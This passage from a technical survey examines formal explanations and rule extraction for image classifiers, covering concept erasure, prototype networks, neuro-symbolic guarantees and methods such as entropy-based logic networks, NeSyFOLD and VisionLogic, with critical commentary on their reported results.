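For $\{H,S\}$ this is $5-2=3$, so the set is correctly rejected, and for $\{H,S,C\}$ it is $6-2=4$. With several classes, one repeats the calculation for the lead over each rival. Orthogonal erasure fits this scheme because its formula is linear in the choice of which concepts to keep. An exact check would therefore take little more computation than the quick one when the head is a single linear layer, but all three of Canizales and colleagues' search procedures rely on monotonicity instead.

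### Searching for the explanations

NaiveEnum tests single concepts, then pairs, and so on, and skips every set that contains an explanation it has already found. With 300 concepts there are 45,150 sets of one or two, and the experiments did not test larger sets.

XpEnum uses the duality between the two kinds of explanation. In each round, it finds a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far, keeps the concepts in that set and erases all the others. If the prediction stays the same, XpEnum shrinks the set of kept concepts to an abductive explanation by trying to remove each concept in turn. If the prediction changes, it shrinks the set of erased concepts to a contrastive explanation. The search ends when every remaining candidate contains an abductive explanation already found.

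XpSatEnum collects the explanations already found for each image in a group, tests each one on every other image in the group, and shrinks those that pass. This finds explanations that many images share, which a search with a limited budget might miss for some of them.

Canizales and colleagues concede that monotonicity can fail, but argue that this doesn't affect the contrastive explanations. They prove that a set is minimal under the quick check exactly when it is minimal under the full definition. The proof is correct, but it requires comparing the set with every smaller subset, whereas XpEnum's shrinking step only tries dropping each member once.

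For the road photograph, XpEnum starts by keeping no concepts, and erasing all four changes the prediction. It then tries to keep them one at a time, in the order $H$, $S$, $C$, $R$. Keeping the hull gives a score of 3, still not a ship, so XpEnum keeps it. Keeping the sea as well gives 5, which is a ship, so the sea stays erased. Keeping the hull and the crane gives 4, also a ship, so the crane stays erased too. Keeping the hull and the road gives 1, not a ship, so XpEnum keeps the road. The resulting set of erased concepts is $\{S,C\}$, although with the road present, erasing the sea alone already lowers the score to 2 and changes the prediction.

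If the search continues in this order, it adds $\{H\}$, $\{H,S\}$ and $\{H,C\}$, which are the explanations for a photograph without a road, and then stops. The correct contrastive explanations are $\{H\}$, $\{S\}$ and $\{C\}$, whose only minimal hitting set is $\{H,S,C\}$. NaiveEnum would find the correct contrastive explanations because it tests the small sets first.

### What the explanations look like

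The experiments covered five models: CLIP, used directly as a classifier, and two versions each of ResNet18 and VGG19. One version of each network was tuned on RIVAL-10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and the other on EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten types of land. CLIP classified images from both datasets.

Canizales and colleagues explain "behaviours", which are sets of images that the model treats in the same way, such as cars it classifies correctly or lakes it misclassifies as pasture. They used at most 700 images per behaviour, and usually had fewer than 100 for a misclassification. To choose the concepts, they started with about 13,000 words that are frequent in photo captions, removed near-synonyms and words without a clear meaning, and kept the 150 to 300 concepts with the strongest average scores for each model.

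With orthogonal erasure or SPLiCE, XpEnum took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images, or under a second per image. Some pixel-level explanations take hours, although a pixel-level verifier proves something stronger. With LEACE, XpEnum often reached its ten-hour limit before finding any abductive explanation.

The next table lists some of the most common explanations and the share of images each applies to. A plus or minus is the sign of the concept's score in the image.

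| Images | Model | Abductive (orthogonal erasure) | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ResNet18 | flight(−), 88%; taxi(+), 86% | civic(+), 88% (LEACE) |
| Frogs | CLIP | reptile(+), 94% | reptile(+), 99% (SPLiCE) |
| Cats | VGG19 | milk(+), 57% | agricultural(−), 35% (LEACE) |
| Annual crops | ResNet18 | plate(+), 99% | brown(+), 100% (orthogonal) |
| Lakes labelled as pasture | VGG19 | fog(+), smoke(+), comet(+) and duck(+) together, 96% | sea(+), 100% (orthogonal) |

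In each of the four behaviours in the paper's main text, five explanations were enough to cover every image under at least one erasure method. Five explanations would be a convenient summary for someone auditing a model, though such a small number is less surprising given how many there are to choose from. For cars, XpSatEnum with orthogonal erasure found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image, and for the mislabelled lakes more than 10,000 abductive ones. Still, the common explanations seem specific to their behaviour, since their coverage fell sharply when the researchers mixed in images from other behaviours. In most cases, the most frequent ones also stayed the same when the researchers split a behaviour's images at random into two halves. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones did.

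Which concepts would change a prediction depends heavily on the erasure method. With orthogonal erasure, the most common contrastive explanation for cars has six concepts and applies to 19% of the images. With LEACE, erasing "civic" alone changes the prediction in 88% of them. No method was consistently best.

Some explanations are odd. For annual crops, two of the five most widespread explanations of CLIP's predictions were $\{\text{fairy}\}$ and $\{\text{coal}\}$. The combination of "smoke", "rat" and "duck" explained why it mistook lakes for forests. VGG19's crop predictions depended on "modest", "memorial" and "jacket". The vocabulary may be partly responsible, because words from captions of everyday photographs fit satellite images poorly and the search returns whichever words lie near the directions the head uses. For VGG19, Canizales and colleagues also suspect that the map to CLIP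 contributes.

To measure plausibility, Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, sorted the concepts into relevant and irrelevant ones for each behaviour. Most explanations were rated plausible or partly plausible, with CLIP scoring highest and VGG19 lowest. But Gemini sorted the words without seeing how the model being explained used them, and its instructions gave "wet" as an example of a relevant concept for "ship", even though the paper names water in ship pictures as a typical spurious correlation. The score therefore measures whether people would associate the words with the class, and a model that recognises ships by the water around them would score well.

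### Do the abductive explanations really suffice?

Canizales and colleagues used orthogonal erasure to test the monotonicity assumption on ten behaviours. They applied the 50 most widespread explanations of each behaviour to five images each, then restored ten randomly chosen concepts one after another, checking the prediction each time. For abductive explanations, the prediction held in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the behaviour, excluding two behaviours that had too few images. For contrastive explanations, the range was 72.0% to 93.9%.

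They take this as support for the assumption "in a probabilistic sense", which is too generous given the lower figures. Each failed check disproves the explanation for that image. For annual crops under ResNet18, 29% of the checks failed, so the explanation was wrong in at least 29% of the tested explanation-image pairs, and in more if the failures were spread out across pairs.

The high success rates are not reliable either. For the lakes that VGG19 labels as pasture, 99.1% of the checks succeeded, the highest rate. Yet according to the table above, keeping only "fog", "smoke", "comet" and "duck" preserves the prediction in 96% of these images, while erasing only "sea" changes it in 100% of them. Erasing only "sea" leaves the other four concepts in place, so in nearly all of these images those four don't suffice. The results for "plate" and "brown" contradict each other in the same way for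 annual crops.

The random test missed this because it restores at most ten of about 200 concepts, whereas the counterexample restores all but one. Canizales and colleagues stayed close to the fully erased vector because they expected most violations there and thought wider sampling would produce too many easy cases, but their results suggest otherwise.

A reported abductive explanation is therefore best read as a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others on the list are erased. This is informative but much weaker than the definition. Contrastive explanations with a single concept are more reliable, because the quick check tests their full definition, which is that erasing the concept changes the prediction.

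### From the head back to the image

Even a correct explanation of this kind only describes how the head responds to erasing the listed concepts. Canizales and colleagues tested what happens when the picture itself changes by having an image generator remove the concepts of a contrastive explanation from photographs. For example, they replaced the sea and freight around ships with white, dirt or grass, and removed drivers and parking areas from pictures of cars. The predictions should have changed if these edits had the same effect as erasure, but they stayed the same for 96% of the edited images.

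The edited images still had positive scores for the removed concepts. Canizales and colleagues conclude that the encoder may infer the sea from its context, such as the ship. Alternatively, the map to CLIP may give every hull a high sea score, as with the boat in the car park. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but either way, "erasing the sea would change the prediction" is false if "the sea" means the water in the photograph.

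The results also exclude some images, because Canizales and colleagues kept only those whose prediction stayed the same under every erasure method when no concept was erased. SPLiCE's reconstruction often changed VGG19's prediction before any erasure, so they dropped SPLiCE for that network. Filtering the images this way is sensible for comparing methods, but it removes the images that the listed concepts represent worst, so coverage of "every image" refers only to the images that remained.

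The concept vocabulary can also be incomplete. For CLIP on RIVAL-10, erasing all 150 concepts changed the prediction in at least three quarters of the images. In the rest, the prediction can stay the same even with every listed concept erased. The empty set then counts as sufficient under the quick check, and the analyst can conclude that the head is using something that isn't on the list.

### Guarantees about prototypes

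Some image classifiers compare parts of an image with stored examples called prototypes. In the best-known design, ProtoPNet, the encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch, and a linear layer turns the activations into class scores. To explain a prediction, the network shows the user the prototypes with the highest activations.

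Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) show why this can mislead in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. In their example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins, and the prototypes are named only to help the reader.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
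| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. ProtoPNet's shortest explanation is the royal beak, with an activation of 8. But another image with the same royal beak activation, and activations of 6 and 7 for the two emperor features, scores 137 for emperor, so the beak alone does not guarantee a prediction of royal.

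To guarantee a prediction, Soria and colleagues add prototypes to the explanation, from highest activation to lowest, until no other class can win. Because of this order, every prototype outside the explanation must have an activation between 0 and the lowest activation inside it. If the explanation contains only the royal beak, whose activation is 8, the others could be as high as 8. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor features and the belly are at 8, the royal crest is at 0, and emperor wins by 216 to 120. Adding the emperor neck patch, whose activation is 3, limits the remaining prototypes to 3. Royal then wins even in the worst case, by 95 to 81, so the two prototypes suffice.

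The neck patch belongs in the explanation even though it counts against the predicted class, because knowing its value is only 3 rules out stronger evidence for an emperor. The same kind of worst-case calculation also gives the correct result for the road, and it needs neither monotonicity nor a verifier.

A more detailed version states how far individual patches are from individual prototypes. The triangle inequality then limits the distances to all the other prototypes:

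$$|d(z,p)-d(p,q)|\ \leq\ d(z,q)\ \leq\ d(z,p)+d(p,q)$$

If a patch $z$ is at distance 1 from the royal beak $p$, and $p$ is at distance 5 from the emperor beak $q$, then $z$ is between 4 and 6 away from $q$. The algorithm adds such pairs of patch and prototype until the prediction is certain, then removes any that aren't needed to keep it certain.

These explanations hold for every image whose activation vectors meet the stated conditions, including untested ones, but they are often very large. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the simple version needed 239 prototypes on average. The version based on the triangle inequality needed 671 pairs for correctly classified birds and all 98,000 possible pairs for misclassified ones. On small images, the triangle-inequality version needed fewer pairs, about 9 for CIFAR-10. The simple version needed more than ten prototypes on average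 for every dataset except MNIST, so ProtoPNet's usual ten are rarely enough.

Soria and colleagues take these sizes to mean that the networks' decisions depend on far more prototypes than the usual explanations show. That is probably partly right, but the explanations are minimal only relative to the bounds. Loose bounds include combinations of activations that no image produces, so tighter bounds could shorten the explanations.

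The triangle inequality applies to true distances, and many newer prototype networks use cosine similarity, which is not one. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, derive replacement bounds for vectors of length 1. If a patch has similarity $a$ to a known prototype, and that prototype has similarity $c$ to another one, then the patch's similarity to the other one lies within

$$a\,c\ \pm\ \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

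For $a=0.9$ and $c=0.2$, the range is from $-0.25$ to $0.61$. Even a close match to one prototype therefore only loosely constrains the match to another, and the explanation has to include several prototypes before the range becomes narrow.

### Guarantees that reach the pixels

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network that recognises symbols in its input with an explicit program that reasons about them. In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain such systems by working back from the output. They first find a minimal set of recognised symbols that guarantees the program's output, then find the pixels that guarantee the network recognises each of those symbols.

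In one example from Paul and colleagues, a system decides whether one handwritten binary number is greater than another. A network reads each digit separately, and a rule compares the results. For 000 and 101, the answer is no. The leading digits, 0 and 1, are enough to establish this, because the first number can then be at most 3 and the second at least 4. Only these two digits need a pixel-level explanation. Verification is also easier, because it involves a small network that reads one digit instead of a large one that handles the whole task. The pixel-level guarantee can be either unrestricted or limited to a radius around the original image.

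The three approaches guarantee different things:

| Approach | What may vary | What the guarantee covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | Which listed concepts remain in one image's activation vector | The head's prediction for that image | A monotonic head, or an exact check |
| Latent prototypes | Any image that meets the stated similarities | The network's prediction | A network built around prototypes |
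| Neuro-symbolic | All pixels outside the explanation, possibly within a radius | The output of the whole system | A program over separately recognised inputs |

Only concept erasure applies to an ordinary, already-trained image classifier, and its guarantee is the narrowest. The prototype guarantee covers new images, but the prototypes have no names. The neuro-symbolic guarantee extends to the pixels and uses named symbols, because the designers chose in advance which symbols the network should recognise and how the program should combine them.

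Paul and colleagues also require the neural inputs to be independent, as they are when each digit has its own image. A hull detector and a sea detector would instead share one harbour photograph as input. If one set of pixels guarantees "hull" and another guarantees "sea", the two sets together still guarantee "ship". But the combined set may not be minimal, because the pixels that guarantee "sea" might also help to guarantee "hull", making some of the hull's own pixels unnecessary.

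## How are rules for a whole class learned from concepts?

An abductive explanation describes the prediction for a single photograph. To describe everything a classifier labels "ship", researchers run many photographs through it and record in a table, one row per photograph, which predicates are true and what the model predicted. They then compress the "ship" rows into a disjunction of conjunctions, a formula that joins several "and" statements with "or".

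Here are five rows for the harbour classifier:

| Photograph | H | S | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ship |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ship |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ship |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not ship |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | not ship |

Each "ship" row becomes a conjunction of all three predicates, with "not" in front of the false ones:

$$(H\wedge S\wedge C)\vee(H\wedge S\wedge\neg C)\vee(H\wedge\neg S\wedge C)$$

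Photographs 1 and 2 differ only in the crane, so their conjunctions merge into $H\wedge S$. Photographs 1 and 3 differ only in the sea, so theirs merge into $H\wedge C$. The class rule is then $(H\wedge S)\vee(H\wedge C)$, which is the classifier's own rule.

Finding the correct rule took some luck. Merging provably preserves the long formula's truth value, but the long formula treats every combination missing from the table as "not ship". The rule "ship if there is a hull" also fits all five rows, because the table has no row for a hull on a trailer. A learner that prefers short rules will pick this incorrect rule.

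Thresholds cause a different problem, because they can give the same row to photographs that the head classifies differently. Photographs B and D from earlier had the scores $(0.6,\,0.6,\,0)$ and $(1,\,0.6,\,0)$. At a threshold of 0.5 both become the row $(1,1,0)$, although the head accepts only D. If 100 photographs share this row and the head accepts 70 of them, no formula over these predicates can match the head on more than 70 of the 100, however long the formula is.

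### Entropy-based logic explained networks

Logic explained networks, introduced above for text, can also take concept scores as inputs. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) gave them a new first layer that weighs the concepts against each other. An older version had to prune most of its connections to produce formulas, which reduced its accuracy.

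The layer computes an importance weight for each concept, separately for every class. It adds up the absolute values of the weights that connect concept $j$ to the next layer, calls the sum $\gamma_j$, and turns the sums into shares:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}},\qquad \tilde\alpha_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{\max_l\alpha_l}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the shares differ. The layer then multiplies each concept score by $\tilde\alpha_j$ before passing it on, so the most important concept arrives at full strength and unimportant ones nearly vanish. If the sums for hull, sea, crane and seagull are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the result depends on the temperature as follows:

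| Concept | $\gamma$ | $\tilde\alpha$ at $\tau=3$ | $\tilde\alpha$ at $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| hull | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| sea | 2 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| crane | 1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| seagull | 0 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

During training, the loss includes a penalty on the entropy of the shares:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_{\text{classes}}\Big(-\sum_j\alpha_j\log\alpha_j\Big)$$

With four concepts, the entropy is about 1.39 if all shares are equal and 0 if one concept has a share of 1. Training therefore favours networks that rely on a few concepts per class, as long as this doesn't raise the prediction error too much. Barbiero and colleagues compared the entropy penalty with the more common penalty on weight size. In a toy task where one class depended only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, the weight penalty left the irrelevant $x_3$ with an importance of about 0.99, while the entropy penalty removed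 it.

After training, they build a truth table for each class, using only the concepts with $\tilde\alpha_j\geq 0.5$ and applying a threshold of 0.5 to both the concept scores and the network's output. Each positive row gives a formula for the examples it describes. They rank these local formulas by how many examples each covers, then join them with "or" one at a time until the class rule's accuracy on validation data stops improving. Standard algorithms can then simplify the result, as in the harbour table.

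Stopping early keeps the rules short. Suppose the classifier accepts 500 of 1,000 photographs, 450 with a hull and sea and 50 with a hull and a crane but no sea. The rule $H\wedge S$ alone has 95% fidelity. Adding $H\wedge C$ raises fidelity to 100% but doubles the rule's length.

A rule can also omit a concept that affects the prediction, because only concepts that pass the cut-off can appear in its formula. At $\tau=1$ in the example above, only the hull passes, but the network still receives the sea score at 37% of its strength.

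Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: predicting whether intensive-care patients recover (MIMIC-II), telling electoral democracies from other regimes (V-Dem), telling odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST) and recognising 200 bird species (CUB). The F1 score measures how well the formulas predict the true classes, fidelity measures how closely they match the network's predictions, and length is the number of terms in a formula.

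| Dataset | Accuracy, network (%) | Accuracy, decision tree (%) | Fidelity of formulas (%) | F1 of formulas (%) | Length, network | Length, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.05 | 77.53 | 79.11 | 66.93 | 3.5 | 66.6 |
| V-Dem | 94.51 | 85.61 | 90.90 | 89.88 | 3.1 | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 99.81 | 99.75 | 99.63 | 99.62 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| CUB | 92.95 | 81.62 | 99.86 | 95.24 | 3.7 | 45.9 |

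Rules of three or four terms that reproduce over 90% of a network's predictions are a very good result. On the patient data, however, the formulas give a different prediction from the network about one time in five, and the decision tree's much longer rules have a slightly higher F1 score.

The bird task is easier than it looks because an attribute counts as present in a photograph only if at least half of the photographs of that species have it, which ties the concepts closely to the species. If the fidelity is an average over the 200 species rules, even a rule that never applied would score about 99.5%, so the F1 score is more informative.

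The length of 50 for MNIST comes from counting every affirmed or denied concept. The concepts are the ten digits, and the rule has one conjunction for each of the five odd digits. Each conjunction affirms one digit and denies the other nine. A person would write the same rule as "one, three, five, seven or nine".

Barbiero and colleagues also measured how often the same concepts appeared in the formulas when they trained networks on different parts of the data. The consistency was 100% for MNIST but only 29% for the patients and 36% for the birds. Each run trains a new network, so the differences don't necessarily come from the extraction. If several concepts usually occur together, different networks can rely on different ones and be equally accurate. But this means that even if an attribute matters in one formula, the next network may not use it.

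These rules describe only the step from concepts to class. For the digits and birds, a separate ResNet10 first turns each image into concept scores. Barbiero and colleagues also trained a network to predict bird species directly from pixels. Its accuracy was 93.10%, almost the same as the entropy-based network's, but that doesn't show that it uses the same concepts. They could have trained an entropy-based network to imitate the pixel model and measured its fidelity to that model, but they didn't. Even in the step from concepts to class, the formula only approximates the network's prediction, whereas in the later Deep Concept Reasoner the rule itself computes the output.

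### Rules over a network's own filters

A convolutional network contains small filters, also called kernels, that slide across the image and respond to local patterns. Each filter outputs a map of where it responds. ERIC, a system by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, turns the filters of the last convolutional layer into predicates and extracts rules with an algorithm similar to a decision tree. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) starts from the same filters but learns the rules differently.

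Each filter's map is reduced to one number, its norm, which is large if the filter responds strongly or in many places. The predicate is true if the norm exceeds 0.6 times its mean over the training images plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is 9.5.

A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then looks for conditions that cover many images of a class and few others. If the conditions still cover some images from other classes, it swaps the roles of the two groups and learns an exception in the same way. Given a table that includes the hull on the trailer, it could describe the harbour classifier with the rule that a photograph shows a ship if there is a hull, unless there is neither sea nor crane. This is logically equivalent to $H\wedge(S\vee C)$. The user can require each rule to cover a minimum number of training images, which shortens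 the rule set by ignoring rare cases.

Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on photographs of rooms and roads and on German traffic signs. They also retrained each network with Elite BackProp, a procedure that makes each class rely on a few strongly responding filters, and extracted rules again. The table shows four of the seven datasets, where length is the total number of conditions in the rule set for all classes:

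| Classes | Fidelity, ERIC | Fidelity, NeSyFOLD | Fidelity, after retraining | Length, ERIC | Length, NeSyFOLD | Length, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 52 | 28 | 12 |
| 5 kinds of room | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 171 | 131 | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 208 | 131 | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 626 | 418 | 99 |

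NeSyFOLD's rules are clearly shorter than ERIC's, but their average fidelity is only slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.70 on the five datasets with figures for both. The reported averages of 0.78 and 0.70 differ more because NeSyFOLD's includes two datasets on which it did well and which ERIC's leaves out.

With ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD's rules match the network's predictions less than half the time. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the thresholds, which discard more information as more filters matter. They also think the network learned poor representations of these rooms, since its own accuracy was only 70%.

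The retrained version has the best results, but Padalkar and colleagues changed the network in order to explain it, so the rules don't explain the original. Someone who has to audit a network that is already deployed can't use this method.

People named ERIC's filters by looking at the images that activate each filter most. NeSyFOLD names filters with an algorithm, using photographs in which annotators have labelled every pixel with its object. For each filter, the algorithm takes the ten images with the strongest response and calculates what share of the highlighted region belongs to each object. It names the filter after the object with the highest share, plus any others that come close. A filter that highlights both cabinets and doors might be named "cabinets1_door1".

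Padalkar and colleagues call this score intersection over union, but their formula divides by the highlighted region alone, which favours large objects. Suppose that of 100 highlighted pixels, 70 fall on a 700-pixel wall and 30 on a 40-pixel bathtub. The wall scores 0.7 and the bathtub 0.3, so the filter is labelled "wall". The actual intersection over union would be $70/730\approx0.10$ for the wall and $30/110\approx0.27$ for the bathtub.

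Their check of the labels is also lenient. They inspected images that the rules had classified correctly and accepted a label if any object it listed was visible in the highlighted region. Labels that list more objects therefore pass more easily, although they are less informative.

### When one neuron stands for one class

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let all the patches exchange information, so they have no filters that respond to local patterns. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) therefore replace the transformer's head with a new layer of 128 neurons and retrain the model. Training gives images of the same class similar activations, keeps most neurons at zero and pushes each activation close to 0 or 1, so applying a threshold of 0.5 afterwards loses little information. FOLD-SE-M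 then learns the rules from the resulting binary values.

For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, three rules reach 99% accuracy:

1. It is a bedroom if there is a bed.
2. It is a bathroom if there is no water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range.
3. It is a kitchen if there is a refrigerator.

The order of the rules matters because the first rule that applies determines the class. The bathroom rule applies only to images without a bed, so its full condition is "no bed and no kitchen equipment". A photograph of a beach also meets this condition, so the rule would classify it as a bathroom.

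On average, the model was about five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary vision transformer, and its rule sets had only 12 conditions. When the task was to classify ten kinds of room, accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. The rules make the predictions themselves, so they can't misrepresent a separate classification head, but they don't explain the ordinary transformer.

The rules are short because Padalkar and Gupta train each neuron to respond mainly to images of one class. The rule sets therefore contain roughly one predicate per class: 3 for 3 classes, 12 for 10 and 44 for 43. This also makes the rules less informative, because most of the decision happens in the network before a rule is applied. For example, "bedroom if neuron 106 is active" may mean little more than "bedroom if the network has recognised a bedroom".

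The neurons' names don't make up for this, because NeSyFOLD's naming algorithm was made for filters and can give neurons misleading labels, as Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge. They found that neuron 106 consistently responds to beds, but the other two neurons in the example respond to mixtures of things.

### Rules for a thousand classes

The image tasks so far had at most 200 classes, and the bird rules depended on labelled attributes. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, without changing the networks. Its method, VisionLogic, uses the neurons that feed the final linear layer.

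To find a neuron's threshold, the method first determines which class the neuron contributes to most, by ranking each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight for that class. It then collects the correctly classified images of that class for which this neuron contributed more than any other. The threshold is the neuron's lowest activation on these images. If the activations are 3.0, 2.1 and 1.4, the predicate is true from 1.4 upwards. One more image with an activation of 0.3 would lower the threshold to 0.3, so a single unusual image can change what the predicate means. In networks whose neurons can also have strongly negative activations, a neuron can have two predicates, one for each sign.

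The explanation of one image is the conjunction of all predicates that are true of it. Unlike an abductive explanation, it isn't guaranteed to determine the prediction, and it may include irrelevant predicates. A class rule joins the conjunctions of all the class's training images with "or". Geng and colleagues found that such rules can be too specific to fit new images well, so they predict classes with a ranking score instead of requiring an exact match.

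For each class, they list every predicate that occurs in its training images, with the most frequent first. A class can explain an image only if all the image's predicates are on its list. Among the classes that pass this test, VisionLogic chooses the one on whose list the image's predicates have the best average rank:

$$S(x,c)=\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\in P(x)}\text{rank}_c(p)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the set of predicates that are true of image $x$, and a lower score is better. Suppose the list for "ship" is hull, sea, crane, in that order. A photograph with a hull and sea scores $(1+2)/2=1.5$. A photograph with only a hull scores 1, the best possible score, although the harbour classifier rejects it. The score does not depend on whether the predicates occurred together in training, so the "and" and "or" of the class rule no longer affect the prediction.

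These are the results on the ImageNet validation images. Agreement is VisionLogic's fidelity to the network. Coverage is the share of images that the correct class's rules can explain.

| Network | Predicates per image | Predicates per class | Coverage (%) | Agreement (%) | Accuracy, VisionLogic (%) | Accuracy, network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9.5 | 567 | 83.48 | 62.21 | 57.83 | 80.86 |
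| ConvNet | 33.8 | 825 | 83.77 | 72.10 | 67.30 | 83.76 |
| ViT | 42.6 | 1,077 | 80.48 | 70.46 | 64.95 | 81.07 |
| Swin | 53.6 | 1,227 | 88.64 | 69.67 | 64.56 | 81.47 |

Agreeing with a network on 72% of images is impressive when there are a thousand classes. Geng and colleagues also say that VisionLogic outperforms the ConvNet once they correct for coverage, but this is true only of top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the correct class is among the first five (97.23% against 96.87%). On the first choice alone, VisionLogic does worse (80.33% against 83.76%). The comparison also favours VisionLogic, because it drops the images that VisionLogic can't explain from VisionLogic's score but not from the ConvNet's.

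### Naming the neurons, and what remains readable

To find out what a predicate responds to, Geng and colleagues replace a region of the image with random noise. If the predicate switches from true to false, it depends on that region. They shrink the region as far as possible, then fill everything else with noise and check that the predicate is still true. Annotators compare the regions from several images and name what they have in common. This is better evidence than overlap with labelled pixels because it tests the effect of changing the input, although an image full of noise is unlike anything the network was trained on.

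Some of the names are convincing. ResNet predicate 489, for example, responds to beaks in jays, vultures and kites. Another predicate responds to the ears of foxes and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. A third responds to a squirrel's tail, but stops responding if the tail moves to another part of the image. Geng and colleagues show selected cases and don't report how many of ResNet's 1,944 usable predicates the annotators could name.

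They also found that the highest-ranked predicates of a class tend to respond to the whole object. The top "church" predicate stays true when any one part of a church is covered, but becomes false when the whole church is covered. A rule that begins with this predicate is therefore nearly circular ("church if church"), as with the neurons for whole rooms.

A person can still read the explanation of a single ResNet image, which has nine or ten predicates. Geng and colleagues use such explanations to study attacks on a network. The formula for one photograph of a jay contained predicates 669, 844 and 489. After the pixels were deliberately changed slightly, the prediction became "tray". Predicates 844 and 489 were still true, but 669 had become false and two new predicates had appeared, of which 1220 raised the score for "tray" the most. In 1,000 successful attacks on ResNet, the main cause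 was new predicates 623 times and lost predicates 377 times. For ViT, lost predicates were the main cause in 653 cases.

The class rules are not readable. On average, a class's list contains 29% of the usable predicates for ResNet and 84% for Swin. Most of Swin's predicates therefore appear in the lists of most classes, and these lists differ mainly in their order. The first few entries are somewhat informative, but they are only the most frequent predicates, not a condition for belonging to the class.

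*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, NeuroLogic, which first looks for neurons that behave alike across a class. For example, it might count a neuron as active for "dog" if it is active in at least 95% of dog images. It then selects the neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to these, and learns thresholds and rules for them. In a small fully connected network, the predicates are linear conditions on the input columns, so nobody has to name them. In an image network, people name the regions whose removal makes a predicate false. One rule for ResNet recognises a dog by its nose, legs and ears. *NEUROLOGIC*, a later paper on the approach, argues that older extraction methods mostly handle small fully connected networks and produce shallow rules that miss high-level concepts.

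### Does a longer rule describe the model better?

| Method | What the rules describe | Fidelity | Length | Who names the predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based network | A concept-to-class network | 79% to 99.9% | 3 to 50 terms per rule | The dataset's annotators, beforehand |
| ERIC | A trained image network | 39% to 89% | 52 to 626 conditions for all classes | People looking at images |
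| NeSyFOLD | A trained image network | 46% to 94% | 26 to 418 conditions for all classes | An algorithm using labelled pixels |
| Transformer version of NeSyFOLD | A new model that includes the rules | Not applicable | 2 to 51 conditions for all classes | The same algorithm |
| VisionLogic | A trained image network | 62% to 72% | 567 to 1,227 predicates per class | Annotators, after testing with noise |

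In the table, fidelity is highest for rules about a network that received named concepts as its input. It is much lower for rules about networks that work from pixels, except when there are only two or three classes. We can't tell from the table which method is best, because the lengths count different things and the tasks differ in difficulty.

Short rules matter because people have to read them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that understanding falls sharply as the number of predicates grows. Barbiero and colleagues cite memory research to support a limit of about nine terms per rule. In principle, a longer rule can always match more rows of the table, as when $H\wedge C$ raised the fidelity from 95% to 100%, so one would expect a trade-off between readability and fidelity.

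The measurements do not show this trade-off clearly. Barbiero and colleagues trained networks on the democracy data with twelve combinations of $\lambda$ and $\tau$. The longest rules, with 3.3 terms on average, had the lowest F1 score (85.5%), while rules with 2.1 terms had the highest (90.2%). ERIC's rules are longer than NeSyFOLD's and have lower fidelity. With ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD uses 131 conditions and still matches fewer than half of the network's predictions.

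The likely reason is that many of the errors arise before rule learning starts. Once a threshold has put accepted and rejected photographs in the same row, extra conditions on the same predicates can't separate them. In these cases, better predicates would help more than longer rules. The predicates here also describe each image as a whole, so even a perfect rule can require a hull and sea, but not that the hull is on the sea.

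## How can an explanation state relations and use background knowledge?

A picture of a face still contains eyes, a nose and a mouth after someone cuts out these parts and pastes them back in the wrong places. The predicates "eyes are present", "a nose is present" and "a mouth is present" are true of both pictures, so no formula that combines them with "and", "or" and "not" can accept the original and reject the scrambled one.

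First-order logic can express how the parts are arranged, because its predicates can apply to the objects in an image as well as to the whole image. For example, $\text{above}(A,B)$ is true if object $A$ is above object $B$, and the variables $A$ and $B$ can stand for any objects. A rule for faces could then be

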